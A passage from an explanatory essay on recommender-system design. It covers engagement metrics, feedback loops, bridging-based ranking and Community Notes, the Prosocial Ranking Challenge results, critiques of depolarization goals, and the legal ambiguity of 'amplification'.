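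The effects on use matter to the business case for engagement. Daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The paper's subtitle refers to less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but Stafford fairly objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Still, the losses were well under a minute a day, and the increase on X means that a platform's existing formula doesn't necessarily maximize even the time people spend there.

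### The feedback loop

These experiments examine separate parts of a process that critics usually describe as a whole. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argue that researchers have defined the three older terms in so many ways that their results can't be compared. They propose measuring what users engage with, what the recommender shows them and what they think.

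In theory, people engage more with some kinds of content, so the recommender shows them more of it. Seeing more of it shifts their beliefs, which makes them engage even more selectively, and the cycle repeats. Designers directly control only how engagement affects what the system shows. How exposure shifts beliefs and how beliefs shape engagement depend on psychology and the rest of society. The cycle has limits, since people have finite time and other sources of information, and a re-ranking stage may enforce some variety.

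In 2023, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani found some support for each link in the loop. Bots that watched partisan videos received more of them. Watching more Fox News had a modest effect on how people voted. People tended to prefer information they agreed with, though usually only weakly. But the effects were small or varied with context, and because each study measured different things, nobody could combine the results into evidence for a full loop. The researchers outlined a study that could provide that evidence. For violent extremism, it would track how often users watch extreme videos, how extreme their recommendations are, and how much sympathy for violence they express in a survey. Three experiments on real users would then test the links using these measures.

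Later work has strengthened the evidence for individual links in the cycle. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with fake accounts and found that the partisan content an account started with systematically affected its later recommendations. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that, in studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, engagement-based ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moralized, emotional political content. This overestimate was linked to stronger intentions to post such content. On Bluesky, though, perceptions changed but behaviour did not, so the cycle seems to have stopped before reaching behaviour, at least over two months.

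The X experiment comes closest to showing a full feedback loop. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, their opinions shifted, and they followed more conservative accounts. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from such accounts. But the experiment doesn't establish that the change of opinion caused the new follows. People may have followed the accounts simply because the algorithm made them visible.

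Epstein and colleagues suggest a different loop, in which users reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, and the users reply again. They say this still needs a causal test. The loop would work without changing anyone's mind. Stray and colleagues held in 2023 that a loop matters only if it changes what people think, but that condition seems too strict, because someone whose feed fills up with posts they despise has a reasonable complaint even if their opinions stay the same.

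### Whether satisfying preferences is enough

Most of these criticisms accept that a recommender should give people what they want, but object that engagement is a poor measure of it. In *Like It or Not* (2026), Khosrowi and Beck question the justification for giving people what they want. They argue that the field defends recommenders by claiming that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, but has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They say it relies on outdated economic theories that decades of research in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

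The Kleinberg model solves only part of this problem, because it separates choice from preference but still equates the user's welfare with satisfying system 2's preferences. Satisfying stated preferences may not improve welfare either. Milli's participants in effect asked for fewer posts from their political opponents, and it is not obvious that seeing fewer would make them better off. The feedback loop, if it exists, makes this problem worse, because a recommender could satisfy preferences it had helped to create.

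This objection applies less to Thorburn, Stray and Bengani than to most, because their 2022 essay on preferences already distinguished what people want from what is best for them. But they don't supply the missing theory either. Khosrowi and Beck think the field can be given a sound basis and outline a research programme to do it.

Some judgements can be made without first settling which theory of welfare is right. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that people said they wanted less and that made them angrier. That would be a success only under an unusual theory of welfare. The choice of theory matters more when the indicators conflict, as in the Netflix engineer's example of documentaries and crime shows.

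## Objectives beyond engagement and how the work was received

A platform that wants to rank by something better than engagement still has to score every item. It can base the scores on surveys, users' own requests, long-term outcomes or approval across political divides. Luke Thorburn has worked mostly on the last of these.

### Surveys, requests and long-term value

A recommender system can include predicted survey answers in an item's score, as in the invented example of the parking argument and the bicycle guide. Stray and five other technologists joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, in telling the US Supreme Court that real answers are scarce because rating an item takes time and attention and brings users no immediate benefit. Using real answers can also have unwanted results. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences became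 less partisan mainly by dropping posts from the other side.

Some platforms are trying to collect more of this feedback. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, a WIRED article by researchers, describes their two years of work with Meta employees on an experimental Facebook feed that responds to participants' feedback over several months. Only users who opted in got this feed, and they probably care more about their feeds than most people do.

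Users could also say what they want in their own words, such as "fewer local rows, more practical advice". A language model can estimate how well each post fits the request, and the platform can add that estimate, multiplied by a weight, to the post's score. In the earlier example, the parking argument had an engagement score of 0.60 and the bicycle guide 0.40. If their fit with the request is 0.1 and 0.9, with a weight of 0.5, the argument scores 0.65 and the guide 0.85. Running a large model on hundreds of candidates at every visit would be expensive, so a platform would probably train a smaller one to imitate it.

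Typing a request takes little effort, and in Shirali's model such low-effort signals make an algorithm easier to steer. But requests are often vague. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that when a user types "politics podcast" into Spotify, the service still has to decide which podcasts to show and in what order. People also use recommenders to avoid asking for each item. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani say that some news recommenders are valuable precisely because they show readers things they didn't know to ask for. So requests can correct a feed, but its ranking formula still needs the other terms.

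Long-term value is harder to put into a formula, because nobody can trace a user's satisfaction with the app six months later to a particular post. A platform can more easily use it to choose between formulas, by giving one group of users new weights, leaving another group on the old ones, and comparing their satisfaction or well-being months later. It then ranks individual posts using the weights that led to better results.

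This method is slow, and creators may change what they post in the meantime. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) recount in *Making Amplification Measurable*. The two groups of users also interact with each other, so the new formula can affect people who are still on the old one.

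*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 researchers and policy specialists including Stray and Thorburn, is mainly about long-term value. It argues that some platforms favour clicks and likes over stronger signals of long-term value because product teams gain from showing short-term growth in use and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers.

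KGI summarizes the report's recommendations as detailed transparency about design, better user choices and defaults, and assessments of long-term impact. Moehring and colleagues reject both blanket bans on personalization and the idea that users must choose between today's feeds and chronological ones. Some evidence supports their doubts about chronological feeds. When Facebook tested one in 2018, users marked more posts as irrelevant, and measures of spam, misinformation and hate speech rose sharply, according to a news report cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology. The recommendations would make it easier to see whether a feed serves its users, but each platform would still decide what counts as value.

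### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking concerns relations between groups, whereas surveys, requests and long-term measures mostly concern the individual user. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which creates space for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". Aviv Ovadya, then an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had proposed the idea earlier.

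Platforms can't measure mutual understanding directly, so they need a proxy. The most common one is diverse approval, meaning approval from people who usually disagree. Thorburn explains the basic procedure in *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation* (2025), an article for the Catalan peace institute ICIP. The platform uses votes or likes to identify groups of people who tend to agree with each other. It then calculates each item's support within each group and promotes items with high support in several groups.

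Suppose 90 readers belong to one group and 10 to another:

| | Approval in group 1 (90 people) | Approval in group 2 (10 people) | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Post B | 70% | 60% | 69% |

Ranking by total approval puts post A first. If the platform instead scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group, A gets 0.1, B gets 0.6, and B comes first. The platform can rank by this score alone or add it to the value model with a weight. If the weight is small, the feed is still ranked mostly by engagement.

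Community Notes, a feature of X, applies diverse approval at scale. Users write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Instead of sorting raters into fixed groups, the algorithm places them along a continuum that it infers from their ratings. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the data:

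rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics, and what remains counts as the note's helpfulness. Suppose posts A and B were notes, the baseline and generosity terms were zero, and the two groups had viewpoints of −1 and +1. Note A would have a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.4, which gives predicted ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 from the two groups. Note B would have a helpfulness of 0.65 and a slant of only −0.05, so it again scores higher than A, even though A has more supporters.

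By November 2025 Meta, TikTok and YouTube were testing similar features. Peacebuilders have used the same principle without a social media feed. In online dialogues run by the Alliance for Middle East Peace, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders arrived at five demands to world leaders that each had over 90% support on both sides, according to ICIP. The participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of how much agreement an algorithm would find among the general public.

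Stray has proposed a different signal from diverse approval. A platform would ask users to rate each political party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and link the answers to the posts they saw shortly before. Posts that tend to precede a smaller gap between the ratings would rank higher. This comes closer to measuring an effect on relations, but each answer follows many posts, so a platform would need a lot of answers to isolate the influence of any one kind of post. Ovadya and Thorburn are sceptical of simply showing people more posts from the other side. Some research suggests that doing this indiscriminately makes relations worse.

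### What could go wrong

A platform that ranks by diverse approval could raise its bridging score by showing more cat videos, which people of all political views like, without improving political discussion. Ovadya and Thorburn concede this, and Thorburn has since described a political version of the problem. People agree more easily on vague hopes for peace than on the exact clauses of an agreement, so ranking by common ground can push ambiguous statements to the top. He acknowledges that some of the highest-scoring statements from the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues are ambiguous in this way, and says he is working on a method to find statements that are both bridging and unambiguous.

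There may also be little common ground. X shows fewer than 10% of Community Notes, which limits their use against falsehoods. Thorburn expects better results in smaller communities where people have time to deliberate and feel shared responsibility.

Platforms may also be unwilling to adopt bridging if it reduces their revenue. Giving more weight to bridging means giving less to engagement, though Ovadya and Thorburn consider it an open question how much the two conflict in practice. They expect bridging to be hardest to maintain where platforms compete intensely for attention. In an October 2023 article for Nieman Lab, they suggested that bridging could reduce the cost of content moderation and build goodwill among regulators. Those savings would have to exceed any loss of advertising revenue.

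A more serious concern is that people on the left and right can agree on something harmful, such as a prejudice against the same minority. Ranking by diverse approval would reward posts that express it. Operators of fake accounts could also pose as members of both sides. And a system that can measure what reduces division can also be set to increase it. Ovadya and Thorburn respond that bridging may need additional constraints, and that platforms rarely examine engagement-based ranking as carefully before they use it. The comparison is fair, but a platform would still have to decide which agreements to exclude.

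### A test of diverse approval on live feeds

Thorburn helped build one of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. It replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Stray and colleagues assigned 1,433 people to this ranking and 2,729 to the control group.

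| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | No significant effect |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | No significant effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
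| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No significant effect |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval also reduced the time people spent on X, while the other four rankings appeared to increase it. On Facebook and Reddit it had no significant effect on time spent. The result is disappointing for Thorburn's proposal but doesn't refute it. The estimated effect of each of the five rankings was a reduction in polarization, and the experiment was better able to detect their combined effect than the effect of any one. Diverse Approval also used a language model to predict what both parties would approve of, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from people.

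The combined reduction in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties was 1.5 points, about as much as the gap grows in two and a half years on average in the US. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. A ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved polarizing posts down the feed, had narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. The similar results make a small real effect more plausible.

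The drop in reported experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarization was also among the least pleasant. Stray and colleagues suspect that bad news or posts that contradicted people's preconceptions caused this. The other ranking that reduced polarization, which also lowered toxic posts, did not cause a significant drop, so it is the more promising of the two.

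The experiment couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, or what creators chose to post. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Their expectation is reasonable but untested, and creators might learn to write posts that merely score well.

### Whether reducing polarization could harm democracy

Some critics object to the goal itself. Clyde (2022) wrote *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* in response to a working paper that Ovadya published with Harvard's Belfer Center before his paper with Thorburn. Clyde, then a doctoral student in computer science, agreed that both engagement-based and chronological feeds serve democracy badly, but doubted that any metric could do better.

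Clyde starts from mini-publics, in which a varied group of citizens meets for a few days to discuss a political issue with trained moderators and experts. These meetings often reduce polarization, but Clyde thinks their democratic value comes from participants leaving with opinions they have thought through and can endorse. An algorithm that predicts which posts will bridge a divide gives users the output of a calculation without that reflection.

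Clyde also feared that a platform pursuing the metric too far might hide or soften dissenting views, since that may be the easiest way to reduce disagreement. He asked whether climate advocates should tone down alarming news so that more people approve of it. He argued that extreme positions are sometimes necessary for society to progress, and that basic rights don't fit into an optimization problem.

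Ovadya and Thorburn cite Clyde's article among the challenges to their proposal. They reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it or make everyone believe the same things. For example, it could show people that their opponents are less extreme than they imagine. They accept that bridging may be wrong for some divides, and would ideally leave the decision to the people affected, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.

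This answers Clyde's objection to the goal better than his objection to the metric. A climate warning that is accurate but unpopular with one party would score badly on diverse approval, whatever the designers intended. Thorburn himself observed that vague statements rise to the top, which supports Clyde's fear of softened language. The objection to the metric is weaker when bridging is one of several ranking terms, because a post can then rank highly for other reasons, such as the reliability of its source. A summary of Ovadya's 2022 report from Harvard's Ash Center says that bridging "is not a silver bullet" and that other reforms are necessary.

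### Why "amplification" is a poor legal term

Lawmakers have tended to regulate the harm rather than specify a better objective, and several proposed laws in the US and EU referred to the "amplification" of harmful content. In their 2022 article on the term, Stray and colleagues argued that it is too ambiguous for law, especially for laws that affect free speech. They found people using it in three ways:

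- **Reach compared with another algorithm.** A court would need to know how far a post would have spread under a different design. Twitter had kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed, so researchers could compare the reach of politicians' tweets in the two groups. Even then, treating a party as a whole or as individual politicians led to seemingly different conclusions. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological feed of every new item would be useless as a baseline.
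- **Distribution of any kind.** If showing a post counts as amplifying it, a ban on amplifying some type of content amounts to a ban on that content. In the US, such a law could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- **Showing people what they didn't ask for.** A judge would have to decide what a user wanted. Someone who searches for "politics" may or may not want to see conspiracy theories about politicians.

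They recommended that lawmakers name their actual goal, such as giving users more control or making platforms explain why a post appeared. In 2023, Stray and colleagues offered researchers a narrower definition, "relative algorithmic amplification", meaning the change in a post's distribution under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. Anyone measuring it should specify the content, the baseline and the time period, and count views of the content rather than reactions to it.

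Holding behaviour constant is difficult because people act differently when an algorithm changes. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, for example, users began to follow new accounts. The definition specifies what researchers should try to estimate, but a court would still struggle to obtain a reliable figure.

### Reception of the series

Most of the evidence on how people received the Understanding Recommenders series comes from its authors. Thorburn himself reported the praise from regulators, researchers and platform employees. The authors also wrote some of the research that cites the series. For example, Ovadya and Thorburn cite the essay on engagement for the claim that engagement can encourage misleading or addictive content.

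According to Thorburn's biography on the KGI site, the blog "has been cited in three US Supreme Court cases involving NetChoice and Google". The citations are in two friend-of-the-court briefs, which together cover all three cases and were filed by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Outsiders file such briefs to offer judges information or arguments. Both briefs cite the same two essays, "How Platform Recommenders Work" and "What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement".

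The earlier brief concerned *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the plaintiffs wanted to hold Google liable because YouTube had allegedly recommended videos by the terrorist group ISIS. The Center cited the essays to explain how platforms rank items and to support its claim that engagement often, but not always, reflects value to users. It argued that platforms can't separate recommending content from displaying it, because any service with more content than it can show must choose what to display. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani make a similar point about amplification and distribution. But Stray was among the technologists who joined the brief, so these citations aren't independent recognition.

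The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) cited the essays again that December in *Moody v. NetChoice* and *NetChoice v. Paxton*, two cases about Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation. This time it used them as background for the claim that ranking is a form of editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' judgments in both cases because neither court had considered the full range of situations the laws covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

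The citations show that lawyers found the essays useful as a plain account of the technology, but they don't show that the justices relied on the essays or agreed with them. The Center did not cite an essay called "What does it mean to align recommender systems?" in either brief.
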